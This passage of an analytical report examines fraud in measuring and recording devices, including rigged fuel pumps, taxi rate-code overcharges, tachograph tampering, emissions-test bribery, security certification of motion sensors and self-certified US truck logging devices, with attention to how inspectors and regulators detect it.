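| Seals on the measuring parts | Reveal a break-in, if someone checks | Miss a device outside the sealed part |
| Periodic re-verification | Catches it | Misses it, because the owner expects the visit |
| Surprise inspection with a reference standard | Catches it | Misses it if staff have a moment to switch it off |
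| Software checksum | Catches altered software | Catches altered software even while the bias is off |

The reference standard for a fuel pump is a measuring can of certified volume. The inspector dispenses fuel into the can until the pump's display shows five litres, then reads the true volume from the can.

WELMEC 7.2, the European guide to software in measuring instruments, asks manufacturers to give the software an identifier that inspectors can check and to protect it against changes. A common way to do this is with a checksum, a short number calculated from the program that almost any change to the program would alter. An inspector compares the pump's checksum with the one on the approval certificate. This check misses a chip added to the wiring, because the chip leaves the program unchanged, and a dishonest program could display the approved number anyway.

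Even when a bias is permanent, it can be hard to prove that the owner caused it. The Allahabad High Court's judgment in *R.S. Filling Station v. Indian Oil Corporation Ltd* (2025) quotes an earlier case in which an oil company opened a sealed diesel pump and found a gear with 39 teeth instead of 38. The extra tooth would change the reading by about 2.6%, or roughly 130 ml in five litres, and the pump was indeed delivering too little. But the official seals were intact, and nobody could explain how the gear had got inside, though a corrupt verifier is one possibility. The judges refused to assume that the dealer had put it there.

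Courts have reached opposite verdicts on switchable devices, depending on what inspectors managed to measure. In 2005, inspectors found two petrol pumps that delivered 100 ml too little in every five litres and had an added circuit controlled by a toggle switch. The official seal was intact because, according to the oil company, it protected the lower part of the pump and the device was in the upper part. In *M/S Lakshami Narain Maheshwari vs Bharat Petroleum Corporation* (2017), the Allahabad High Court upheld the decision to end the dealership because the inspectors had measured the shortfall itself.

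In May 2017 inspectors tested six nozzles at R.S. Filling Station, and every delivery was correct. But two pulser cards, the circuit boards that turn the flow of fuel into electrical pulses, looked altered. One manufacturer noted a missing resistor and extra solder on its card but didn't test it. The other saw signs of soldering on its card, which worked normally. Indian Oil ended the dealership on the theory that someone had removed a chip before the test. In April 2025 a court overturned the decision, partly because the only evidence that the cards could affect deliveries was an email the dealer had never seen. The correct deliveries didn't show whether the pumps had been rigged, because a rigged pump also delivers the right amount when its cheating device is switched off.

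### New York's out-of-town rate

New York's taxi drivers could overcharge without tampering with the meter. The normal rate was 40 cents for each fifth of a mile, or for each minute in traffic. For the part of a trip outside the city in Nassau or Westchester, the driver pressed a button for rate 4, which doubled both charges. Some drivers pressed it inside the city. Testing the meter over a measured mile at the normal rate would not have detected this.

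New York City's taxi regulator discovered the practice after a passenger complained in July 2009 that the fare was rising too quickly, according to *Testimony for the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission* (Yassky, 2010). The taxi's GPS equipment recorded each trip, so an investigator could see that the driver had used rate 4 on a journey entirely within the city. The regulator estimated that he had overcharged passengers by more than $40,000 in six months.

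The regulator then searched its records of 361 million trips. DNAinfo (2010) reported the first estimate of the total overcharge, and Newsday the first count of drivers. Two months later, NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Taxi and Limousine Commission Releases Rate Code 4 Overcharge Review Findings* (2010) cut all the figures sharply:

| | March 2010 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharged trips | 1.8 million | 286,000 |
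| Drivers | 35,558 | 21,819 |
| Total overcharge | $8.3 million | Almost $1.1 million |

Many drivers had pressed the rate 4 button by mistake at the end of a ride, when they meant to stop the meter. A third of the data included the time the driver pressed it, so the regulator excluded trips where rate 4 was on for less than 20% of the journey. For the rest, it calculated the highest fare the normal rate could have produced:

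maximum fare = $0.40 × minutes + $0.40 × fifths of a mile

This maximum is higher than any honest fare because it includes both time and distance charges for the whole trip, while the meter charges for only one at any moment. In an invented example that leaves out the starting charge, a three-mile trip lasts 15 minutes, six of them in traffic. The honest fare is $8.40 and the maximum is $12. A driver who used rate 4 throughout would charge $16.80 and be flagged, but one who used it for a third of the fare would charge $11.20 and go undetected. The May figures are therefore a cautious minimum, and a much better basis for accusing anyone than the March figures.

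Of the drivers who remained, 13,315 had overcharged only once or twice, but 88 had done so at least 500 times each, which is hard to explain as accidental. The meter had always displayed the number of the rate in use, but few passengers knew what it meant. The regulator had a plain warning added to the screen in the back of the cab.

### Remote-controlled pumps in Uttar Pradesh

Complaints from customers also prompted the 2017 investigation in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, according to NDTV. A tip-off then led police to an electrician who fitted pumps with a remote-controlled chip. Business Standard reports that the chip cut the amount of fuel delivered by 5–10% and cost about 3,000 rupees, while The Week gives a price of 30,000. An official told NDTV that each station was making over 50,000 rupees a day from it, so a station would have recovered the cost of a chip on the first day at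 either price.

Estimates of how many stations had one differ enormously. A senior police officer told The Week that it was 80% of the pumps in the state. The electrician admitted selling chips to more than 1,000 owners, according to Scroll.in's *At least 23 people arrested for petrol pump fraud in Lucknow*. Rajya Sabha's *Tampering of meters at petrol pumps* (2018) lists the dealerships that state-owned oil companies terminated for proven tampering. Millennium Post's *6,600 UP petrol pumps to be monitored daily* (2017) supplies the approximate number of stations to compare them with:

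| Basis | Stations | Share of 6,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer's estimate | About 5,280 | 80% |
| Electrician's admission | More than 1,000 | More than 15% |
| Dealerships terminated in 2017–18 | 108 | 1.6% |

The 80% figure is the least credible. Police found chips at nine of the first 11 stations they raided, according to Business Standard's *All Petrol Stations in Uttar Pradesh to be re-assessed* (2017), but they chose those stations because they had specific information about them. The 1.6% figure is probably too low, because publicity about the raids gave other owners time to remove their chips, and the oil companies needed proof.

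Routine inspections had found almost no tampering. The companies terminated only two dealerships for it in each of the two previous years, although police believed the fraud had been going on for ten years. Lok Sabha's *Under-measurement/Adulteration of Petrol* (2018) records 70,704 inspections in the state over three and a half years, or about three per station per year. The best explanation for the jump to 108 terminations is that investigators learned what to look for, since nothing suggests that the fraud grew fiftyfold.

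### Comparing deliveries with sales in Greece

Greek petrol stations must have an inflow-outflow system, which compares the fuel they receive with the fuel they sell and reports to the tax authority, AADE. It applies the same logic as an energy balance on a power line:

expected stock = opening stock + deliveries − recorded sales

Suppose a station starts with 5,000 litres, receives 20,000 and records sales of 18,000. Its tanks should then hold 7,000 litres. If the pumps deliver 5% less than they display, only 17,100 litres have left, and the tanks hold 7,900. The 900 extra litres are a warning sign even though each customer's receipt looks normal.

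A bias of 0.5% would leave only 90 extra litres. Petrol shrinks by roughly 0.1% for each degree it cools, so a 20,000-litre delivery that cooled by five degrees would lose about 100 litres, which would hide the surplus. The comparison is therefore much better at detecting large biases than at detecting a pump set at the edge of its tolerance.

The owner also controls the tanks and has access to the equipment that monitors them. Euro2day's *Tampered pumps* reports that surplus fuel usually ends up on the black market. In November 2026, AADE closed a station in Volos for two years after inspectors found hundreds of litres stored outside the monitored system, according to Dnews (2026). Protothema's *AADE seals three gas stations in Attica for two years* (2025) describes stations where inspectors found signs of tampering in both the pumps and the monitoring software. Someone who falsifies both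 the pump readings and the tank data can hide a surplus.

AADE can't punish a station on the system's warning alone. Police and inspectors follow it up with surveillance, sometimes posing as customers or tanker drivers, according to Euro2day. In one such operation, police arrested 13 people over software that altered pumps remotely and overcharged customers by an average of 10%, according to 24 Chasa's *В Гърция арестуваха 13 души заради измами с горива*. Police believe the group had operated since at least 2021, when stations already had the older monitoring system. Only about 40% of stations had completed a compulsory upgrade by mid-2026, and AADE had given stations outside Attica and Thessaloniki until the end of the year.

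### Buying fuel in secret

A customer who suspects a pump can complain or ask for a test on the spot. Indian stations keep a calibrated five-litre measure for this, according to Rajya Sabha (2025). But a dealer with a remote control can switch the bias off before the test. Customers also can't detect small errors, because a car's fuel gauge won't show a missing quarter of a litre. The complaints in New York concerned a doubled rate, and those in Uttar Pradesh concerned pumps that were short by several percent.

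Secret test purchases avoid alerting the dealer. In March and April 2026, the National Technical University of Athens made 200 of them in specially equipped cars, according to Skai's *«Κλέβουν» στο λίτρο* (2026). The researchers weighed the fuel and used its density, corrected for temperature, to calculate the volume:

volume delivered = mass / density

For example, if the station charges for 30 litres and the fuel weighs 21 kg at a density of 0.75 kg per litre, the car has received 28 litres, 6.7% less than the station charged for.

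In Attica, the region around Athens, 23.1% of deliveries were short, compared with 18.6% in Thessaloniki. Greek authorities' inspections of the fuel market in 2025 found violations in 1,403 of 16,450 cases, or 8.5%, according to Euro2day. That lower rate is compatible with the university's because it includes checks of fuel quality and transport, and because dealers can behave differently when they know an inspector is watching.

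Newsbomb's *Ένα στα τέσσερα πρατήρια κλέβει στην αντλία* (2026) gives figures for the previous year, which allow a comparison by size of shortfall:

| Deliveries in Attica | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | 66.9% | 76.9% |
| Small shortfall | 4.6% | 12.3% |
| Larger shortfall | 28.5% | 10.8% |

The 2026 figures come from 130 purchases, so the total share of short deliveries has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the 2025 sample was similar, the fall in larger shortfalls is too big to be mostly due to chance. ΣΕΕΠΕ's *Ελληνική Αγορά Καυσίμων 2020-2026* (2026), a presentation by the fuel companies' trade association, confirms that shortfalls of 1–2% became more common while larger ones declined.

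AADE had closed 66 stations in Attica by then, which could explain the drop in large shortfalls but not the rise in small ones. Some dealers had probably reduced their cheating instead of stopping. A station that cut its shortfall from 8% to 1.5% would still keep three-quarters of a litre from every 50-litre sale, and its customers would be even less likely to notice.

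## Corrupt installers, calibration workshops and meter readers

In intermediary corruption, a person trusted to make a record reliable makes it unreliable in return for a bribe or just the customer's future business. A corrupt verifier would be an example, and is one possible explanation for the wrong gear in the Indian diesel pump.

A tachograph will show 81 km/h when the truck is doing 90 if a workshop enters 8,889 pulses per kilometre instead of the correct 8,000. The fitter may have done this for money or measured the tyres badly. As with fuel pumps, a run of errors in the same direction, here in the customers' favour, would point to fraud. An operator who removes an emulator before the appointment and refits it afterwards commits a different fraud, in which the workshop's settings are correct and the fitter is honest but deceived.

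### What a workshop can do that an operator can't

Tyres wear, sensors fail and clocks drift, so somebody must be able to open a tachograph and change its settings. If operators could do this themselves, they would have little need for emulators to falsify records. The EU's tachograph regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) therefore reserves the workshop card for designated staff of approved workshops, fitters and manufacturers.

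| Power | Honest use | Corrupt use | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing the sensor | Showing later interference | Leaving a seal that survives interference | A close look at the seal |
| Setting the calibration | Matching the unit to the truck's tyres | Making the unit under-record | A test over a measured distance |
| Pairing a sensor | Replacing a failed one | Connecting an altered one | The unit's log of pairings |
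| Changing the clock | Correcting drift | Making past entries unreadable | Copies kept outside the unit |

If a bribed fitter has attached the seal wire so that it loosens instead of breaking, an inspector who finds it intact will conclude that nobody has touched the sensor. Without the fitter's help, a driver would have to break the seal and then repair or forge it.

According to Anderson's 1998 study, corrupt fitters also often set paper-chart tachographs to show about 90% of the true speed. Each truck carried a plate recording the official setting, so if the instrument's actual setting differed and its seal was intact, investigators could prove that the workshop had miscalibrated it intentionally. Anderson doubted that the planned digital system would offer equivalent proof.

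The most surprising thing a workshop card can do is change the clock. *Monitoring and Metering* gives the example of a card used to set a vehicle unit's clock back from 10 July to 8 July, which makes the entries for 9 and 10 July unreadable. The driver's card keeps its own record, so an inspector with both records may still be able to recover the missing days.

Some hauliers have had these powers in-house. In 1998, Anderson noted that the authorities could approve the workshops of large, trusted operators as tachograph fitters, while small operators had to use someone else's. A haulier with its own approved workshop could tamper with its tachographs without having to bribe an outside fitter.

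### Who has gone to prison

In 2019, a British court sentenced three men to a total of nine years in prison for manipulating tachographs and laundering money. They had made, supplied and fitted interruptors, according to Logistics Manager's *Three convicted of industrial scale tachograph manipulation* (2019). Transport Engineer's *Three men clock up nine years for tacho fraud* reports that the case began when examiners stopped a lorry near the M6 motorway and found an illegally modified tachograph. The investigation took four and a half years.

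A Belgian case took even longer. In 2016, police stopped two men on their way to a transport company and found manipulation equipment in their car. Trans.info's *Two years in prison and multimillion confiscation for tachograph tampering* reports that a court in Veurne eventually sentenced each of them to two years in prison and a €160,000 fine. Prosecutors also seized $2.2 million and €1 million. The men had sold software and could supply pre-rigged tachographs.

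None of these reports says that the defendants worked for an approved workshop. That is weak evidence that approved workshops are honest, because both investigations started with a roadside stop rather than a workshop check. A false calibration is harder for an officer to recognise as illegal than an interruptor, because the calibration looks like authorised work.

Older British cases also involved installers. Commercial Motor's *Haulier and inventor jailed for tacho scam* describes the first conviction of an operator and an installer for conspiring to break the tachograph rules. The haulier, whose lorries had covered more than 27,000 unrecorded miles, was sentenced to nine months in prison and the installer to six. In a later case, a judge fined a man £10,000 for running an illegal tachograph repair workshop. Commercial Motor (2000) reports that the fine followed an operation lasting two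 and a half years.

Sweden has since made it easier to punish suppliers. According to Trans.info (2026), tampering has been punishable there by up to a year in prison since 1 August 2026, and the law also covers people who make or sell manipulation devices.

### Why an honest workshop can lose customers

Corruption doesn't require unusually bad people if the market rewards it. The argument has five premises:

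1. The operator chooses the workshop.
2. The operator pays it.
3. The operator can take his business elsewhere.
4. The operator values leniency.
5. The authorities rarely recheck the workshop's work.

If all five premises are true, a strict workshop loses customers to a lenient one even if nobody discusses a bribe. The fourth is false for honest hauliers, who only want a valid certificate. The other four hold in any inspection market where owners shop around, including the car emissions testing that many countries require.

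### Twenty-dollar bribes in Mexico City

In 2003, car owners in Mexico City had to pass an emissions test twice a year at one of 80 licensed centres, nearly all of them private. A computer read the exhaust directly, so the technician couldn't type in a false reading, but he did type in which car was being tested. For a bribe, he could test a clean "donor" car and file its emissions under a dirty car's registration.

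Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, found a trace of this in the official data. If a technician uses one donor for several customers, consecutive readings in the same lane will be suspiciously similar, even when the cars on record are very different. In simplified form, her model is:

reading = *γ* × previous reading in the lane + reading expected for this kind of car + error

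Without cheating, the previous customer's car should not help predict the next one, so *γ* should be zero. Similar cars might arrive together, for example from one company's fleet, so Oliva also controlled for readings in neighbouring lanes at about the same time.

The test found evidence of cheating at 63 of the 80 centres. About four would be expected by chance at the 5% significance level. The similar readings also tended to be only minutes apart, which makes sense if the technician left the donor car connected.

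A much smaller share of owners than of centres was involved. Oliva estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of older cars paid a bribe, of about $20 on average. The published version, Oliva (2015), keeps both figures. Nobody observed the payments, so the figures come from a model of owners' choices. Undercover reporters had found similar bribery in 2002, when six of the seven centres they visited passed a polluting car for a "tip" of $5–40.

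Mexico City already had surprise inspections, approved software and compulsory cameras with public video. The cameras evidently didn't prevent the fraud, perhaps because nobody compared the car in the lane with the one on the certificate.

### Leniency without bribes in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Outright bribes appear to be rare in this market. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete on price. Many also repaired cars, and keeping a customer could be worth far more than the test fee. One car in the study, a 2006 Jeep, was likely to need over $2,200 of service and repairs a year.

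The tests relied on the car's on-board diagnostics. A mechanic could erase a stored fault before the test. The car also reported whether its checks had run since then, but the rules allowed some checks to be incomplete.

A station's pass rate was roughly 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), after controlling for the cars' make, model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so this difference equals a little over 1% of failures. Customers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

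Competition is the most likely explanation, though stations with many rivals may differ in other ways. Stations that tested only their own organisation's fleet did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby, and the link between competition and leniency was stronger for cars whose results were easier to manipulate.

Nearby rivals have a small effect. The average station had 1.6, which would account for only about 2% of failures. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York that stations fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed. A station with no rivals nearby can still lose customers to one across town, so counting rivals within two blocks probably captures only part of the competitive pressure.

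Local governments, universities and utilities ran most of the fleet stations, and they had little to gain from passing a dirty van. A haulier with its own tachograph workshop gains directly from a false record, so the fleet stations are no reason to trust such workshops.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, went further and changed the market. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported their emissions to the regulator. The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the existing system, and the other got a new one for two years:

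- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors must often have skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

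Repeat visits to factories under the old system showed that 29% of the auditors' readings were falsely below the legal limit. The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same pattern held among firms that audited factories under both systems, so the improvement came from the terms of the work rather than from finding more honest auditors. Factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator's penalties were harshest.

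Because factories were randomly assigned to the new system, this is the strongest evidence that the conflict of interest causes false reports. But those factories got all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue plausibly that the changes depend on each other. For instance, higher pay alone would leave room for side payments, and an auditor who needs factories to rehire him would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

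Gujarat's old rules already required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but neither rule changed who chose or paid the auditors.

### What a meter reader can sell

A corrupt meter reader can do less than a corrupt fitter, because the meter keeps counting consumption no matter what he writes down. Suppose a household uses 300 kWh a month and pays him to report 200. After a year the meter's total is 1,200 kWh ahead of the utility's books, and the next honest reader will find the difference. The bribe therefore only delays the bill, unless the reader keeps the route or a colleague replaces the meter and loses the old total. Regularly changing readers' routes is a cheap defence.

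*Monitoring and Metering* gives no figures for false reading dates, and some meter readers who record them may only be hiding that they finished a round late. Utility staff have more to sell when they can change a meter's settings or create credit. The FBI suspected the former in Puerto Rico, and Eskom suspected the latter in South Africa. The spot check in Puerto Rico can't measure staff corruption, because customers could alter meters too.

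Smart meters eliminate meter readers' visits and the false dates that came with them. But technicians still have to install and configure the meters, and a corrupt technician can cause a permanent error that changing meter readers' routes will not reveal.

### Does oversight only move the problem?

Each remedy for intermediary corruption gives someone else the chance to be corrupt:

| Remedy | What it takes away | Who must now be honest |
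|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The operator's choice of a lenient workshop | The office that assigns workshops |
| Central payment | The operator's control over the fee | The office that pays |
| Repeat checks | The workshop's confidence that nobody will look | The second inspector |
| Personal licences | The fitter's anonymity | The fitter's employer |
| Logged interventions | The fitter's ability to deny what he did | Whoever keeps and reads the log |

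British ankle tags show the problem with central payment. The government paid Serco and G4S per tag to monitor offenders. From 2005, both charged it for tagging people who were in prison, abroad, acquitted or dead, according to *Monitoring and Metering*. Serco's auditor, Deloitte, was supposed to provide a further check, but was itself fined over its audits. The people wearing the tags had no say in who monitored them, but paying per tag had replaced one motive for false records with another. Gujarat's flat fee and accuracy bonus were better designed to avoid this.

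Personal licences look like the weakest remedy. Ireland requires tachograph fitters to be of good repute and to use a workshop card registered to them, according to NSAI's *Conditions of Approval as a Tachograph Workshop* (2026). This addresses the old difficulty of proving which fitter applied a seal, but the pressure to cheat often comes from the employer. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt their new station's pass rate. In New Zealand, a mechanic carried out vehicle inspections without authority for a month because his employer, a licensed inspector, told him to. The transport agency, NZTA (2025), learned of it from a tip-off. Britain checks mechanics' criminal records before issuing a workshop card, but the owners of crooked firms have started new firms using nominee directors.

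Logs help only if they are clear and someone reads them. One tachograph log was unclear because it used the same code for sensor pairings and power cuts. A record of clock changes should also exist outside the vehicle unit, because a clock change can make the unit's own entries unreadable.

Repeat checks have the best claim to reduce corruption instead of moving it, because they raise the price of a bribe. A technician who thinks only about money will refuse one unless:

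bribe > chance of detection × what he loses if caught

If losing his job would cost a technician $4,000 (an invented figure), a $20 bribe is worth taking only when the chance of detection is below 0.5%. If the chance were 20%, he would want a bribe of more than $800, and few drivers would pay that to pass an emissions test. The chance of detection is lower than the share of work rechecked, because an honest reading can also differ from the second one, so a mismatch does not prove fraud.

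The second inspector could take bribes too, but the operator would have to corrupt two people without knowing in advance whether the second was coming or who it would be. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings could never audit those factories themselves, so they had no future business there to protect.

Tachograph calibrations should be easier to recheck than factory emissions, which change from day to day. A truck that leaves a workshop with the wrong setting will still have it a week later, so a second workshop chosen by the authorities could find it. But this second check would miss an emulator the driver had removed that morning.

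## Independent security certification and self-certification

A second workshop can find a wrong setting in a tachograph, but not a flaw that the manufacturer built into every unit. Such flaws have to be found during the approval process, before a model goes on sale. The EU makes tachograph manufacturers submit their devices to an independent laboratory, which tries to defeat their security. The United States lets makers of electronic logging devices, which record truck drivers' hours, self-certify that their products meet the rules.

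A security certificate is a certification body's statement that one version of a product met a written list of requirements, against attackers of a stated ability. If the manufacturer changes the software, the certificate doesn't cover the new version. If the list omits a type of attack, a product vulnerable to that attack can still get a certificate, much as Volkswagen's diesels got type approval by passing the prescribed test.

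A claim that the whole system resists fraud would also have to cover the seals, the workshops and the roadside officers. The EU once wanted something close to this. According to Anderson, a draft regulation agreed in 1997 required "the total system" to be tamperproof, and Britain had asked for type approval to depend on the security of the system as a whole. He replied that the smartcards of the time made this impossible. The EU now has separate security requirements for the vehicle unit, the motion sensor, the cards and any external satellite receiver.

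### How a motion sensor gets its certificate

Laboratories evaluate tachograph components under Common Criteria, the international standard that also covers some parts of German cash-register devices. For a motion sensor, the process has five steps:

1. A public body writes a protection profile, which sets the requirements for a type of product. The one for motion sensors is the Joint Research Centre's *Digital Tachograph* (2017). The profile has a certificate of its own, which BSI's *Digital Tachograph* (2017) lists as valid until May 2027.
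2. The manufacturer writes a security target, which explains how its own sensor meets each requirement. It can add requirements but not drop any.
3. A laboratory studies the design, tests the sensor and attacks it. One example is the evaluation described in Applus+ Laboratories' *LESIKAR, a.s. trusted Applus+ to conduct the Common Criteria EAL 4+ security*.
4. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate for that version. The database sec-certs has a 2018 German certificate for release 1.0 of Continental's KITAS 4.0 sensor, and a separate one from 2020 for release 1.10.
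5. The manufacturer applies for type approval, for which the certificate is only one of the conditions.

The assurance level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, on a scale from 1 to 7, not how strong the product is. Motion sensors need level 4 with two additions. One requires more detailed testing of the sensor's internal parts, and the other requires the laboratory to try attacks of "high" potential.

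Evaluators rate an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. A certified sensor should resist every attack they can devise that is rated high or lower. If someone breaks it with a more demanding attack, the certificate was still correct.

Anderson doubted in 1998 that such testing would show whether tachographs were fit for purpose. The laboratories in ITSEC, a European forerunner of Common Criteria, were accustomed to evaluating military computers for NATO. An early set of test criteria for smartcards had emphasised keeping the chip's design secret, which he considered nearly pointless when attackers could buy microscopes. The motion-sensor profile still treats the design as something to protect, but it also covers the methods drivers actually use, such as applying magnets, interfering with the power supply and disconnecting the sensor from the gearbox.

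FMV, Sweden's certification body, charges for the extra scrutiny on top of its standard fees. Its *Scheme Note 20 Security Evaluation and Certification of Digital Tachograph Sensors* adds 80 hours of charges for the two additions and 16 hours for checking the security target against EU law. Other countries in the worldwide Common Criteria arrangement recognise these certificates only at level 2.

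### What the certificate leaves to other people

The profile divides the work of stopping fraud between the sensor and the people around it:

| Attack | What the sensor must do | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the signal in the cable | Let the vehicle unit verify that the data are authentic | Fit a type-approved vehicle unit |
| Holding a magnet near the sensor | Be immune, or allow the vehicle unit to record a fault | Read the fault record |
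| Opening the sensor's case | Detect it, even after six months without power, or show visible damage | Read the record or look at the case |
| Unscrewing the sensor from the gearbox | No specific requirement to detect it | Seal the sensor and check the seal |
| Pairing the sensor with the wrong unit | Pair only when a workshop card is present | Approve and supervise honest workshops |

The Joint Research Centre states that the sensor's security depends on national authorities approving trustworthy workshops and continuing to check them, and on officers inspecting sensors regularly and at random. If these conditions don't hold, the sensor may not be secure.

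The certificate remains accurate even if a bribed fitter leaves the seal loose and the driver unscrews the sensor, because sealing the sensor was the fitter's job. Emulators that acted before encryption also exploited this gap in what the certificate covers.

Even the sensor's own fault records depend partly on the workshop. The sensor has no clock, so the vehicle unit adds the date and time to these records, and a workshop card can change the unit's clock.

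ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Digital Tachograph Motion Sensor PP Clarifications* (2025) so that everyone would apply the 2017 protection profile in the same way. This suggests that laboratories or certification bodies had been interpreting it differently.

### Certified tachographs that needed repairs

Vehicle units also need a Common Criteria certificate before they can get type approval. In 2026, security updates nevertheless became compulsory for two models of the second-version smart tachograph, which the Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* identifies:

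| Model | Vulnerable software | Update compulsory from |
|---|---|---|
| VDO DTCO 1381 4.1 | 04.01.26 | 15 July 2026 |
| Stoneridge SE5000-8.1, revisions B to E | 1214 and 1619 | 1 September 2026 |

The list does not describe the flaws, which is sensible while many units still have them, but it means outsiders can't judge how urgent the repairs are. The need for an update doesn't prove that anyone has used a flaw to falsify records.

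Units already in trucks must have the update by their next periodic inspection, and new units must have it when a workshop installs them. The Institute of Transport Administration's *Commission confirms Smart Tachograph Version 2 mandatory software update* (2026) told British operators to update VDO units "with immediate effect", but gave the same deadline.

With inspections up to two years apart, the longest wait depends on the date of the last one. For a VDO unit with the vulnerable software:

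| Last inspection | Next inspection due | Time without the update after 15 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 5 days |
| 15 July 2025 | 15 July 2027 | 1 year |
| 14 July 2026 | 14 July 2028 | 2 years |

A Stoneridge unit could go without the update until 31 August 2028. If inspections were spread evenly over the two years and every operator waited for the deadline, the share of vulnerable units still in use after *t* months would be:

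share still vulnerable = 1 − *t* / 24

Half the trucks would still be waiting for the update after a year, and the average wait would be 12 months. Some trucks will need it sooner, for example because a change of tyre size requires a new calibration.

Inspections will come in waves. Units that hauliers installed just before the replacement deadlines of December 2024 and August 2025 are due for inspection by late 2026 and August 2027 respectively. The deadline for vans, 1 July 2026, fell two weeks before VDO's update became compulsory for new installations, so an owner who had a tachograph with the old software fitted in late June could legally leave it unrepaired until June 2028.

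The two-year cycle spreads out the workshops' work, but it is a poor deadline for fixing a security flaw because dishonest hauliers who know how to exploit the flaw have good reason to wait. Waiting does little harm when a haulier is honest, so authorities could have reduced the risk by setting an earlier deadline for hauliers with a record of tachograph offences.

### Who pays for the update

trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?* reports that the two manufacturers have taken opposite approaches. Stoneridge says it will pay for its updates. AUMOVIO, the former Continental business behind VDO tachographs, makes operators buy a voucher to get the software.

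The International Road Transport Union (IRU) argues that operators bought devices the authorities had approved and shouldn't have to pay for flaws found later. It points to Stoneridge as evidence that a charge is avoidable under EU rules. The Polish hauliers' association TLP has demanded free updates, refunds for operators who have already paid, and compensation for the extra workshop labour. It says it has prepared legal action in case AUMOVIO refuses.

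The hauliers have the better argument, since they couldn't have examined the software before buying it. Charging for the update also gives them a reason to put it off. Manufacturers might respond to free updates by raising the price of new tachographs, but a company that expects to pay to fix its mistakes has more reason to find them before the sale. But it also has more reason to keep quiet about a flaw it discovers later, so regulators would need other people looking for flaws too.

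Anderson argued in 1998 that tamper resistance was useful but would eventually fail, so designers should plan for recovery from the beginning. The 2026 updates illustrate both the failure and the recovery. Either the laboratories missed these flaws or new attacks appeared after the tests, but the authorities knew exactly which versions were vulnerable and could make replacing them compulsory. The updated software has new type-approval numbers, so the repairs also went through an approval process. That protects users from a careless repair but leaves a known flaw open for longer.

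### American logs that manufacturers certify themselves

An electronic logging device, or ELD, takes data from a truck's engine and records when the driver is driving. Most American truckers who have to log their hours have needed one since 2017. The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), requires each vendor to certify on an online form that it has sufficiently tested every model and version. The consultant Brandon Wiseman, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking, says the agency has not historically tested devices, checked their software or inspected their hardware before listing them.

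FMCSA's list of revoked electronic logging devices had hundreds of entries by December 2025, according to Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025). Bulk Transporter counted 62 new entries that year, while Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reports that the agency removed 25 devices. The higher figure may include devices that vendors withdrew themselves. Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) reports 79 removals from January 2025 to May 2026.

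A much larger removal followed on 12 November 2026, when the agency revoked 121 devices and vendors withdrew another 12, for the total of 133 reported by Garner-Bunch (2026) in *Cracking down on fraud*. The agency had revoked only 60 earlier that year, according to Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026).

None of these counts shows how many trucks had a bad device, because one model may have ten users and another thousands. According to Mondaq, many brands also share the same software. One flaw can therefore lead to several revocations, or remain in devices sold under another name after a single revocation.

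### The fraud that inspectors found

Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* lists three kinds of fraud that the US Department of Transportation described when it announced the purge:

- Drivers telephoned a support line, and the vendor's staff erased their driving time and entered rest periods while they were still on the road.
- A vendor uploaded false logs during a roadside inspection to hide that the driver had exceeded his hours.
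- Logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, because someone had shortened the recorded driving time.

A 650-mile trip takes ten hours at 65 mph. If the log shows the same distance in five hours, the driver appears to have half a day's driving left, but the implied speed is 130 mph. In a video the department released, a driver makes a call from his cab and receives a fresh 14-hour shift within seconds.

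These are still allegations. Garner-Bunch reports that the department did not name the vendors because its investigations were continuing. The 121 revocations are also not necessarily 121 frauds, since the agency gave no reasons for individual devices. It reinstated one of them, the Forza ELD, after six days, which the rules allow once a vendor has corrected the deficiencies.

CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* mentions reports that vendors had cold-called hauliers offering to help them cheat. If these are true, some vendors were selling the fraud themselves, and a signed declaration from such a vendor is worthless. A laboratory would have a good chance of finding a hidden editing function in a device, but it could easily miss support staff who edit logs on the vendor's server unless the requirements covered the server and the people with access to it.

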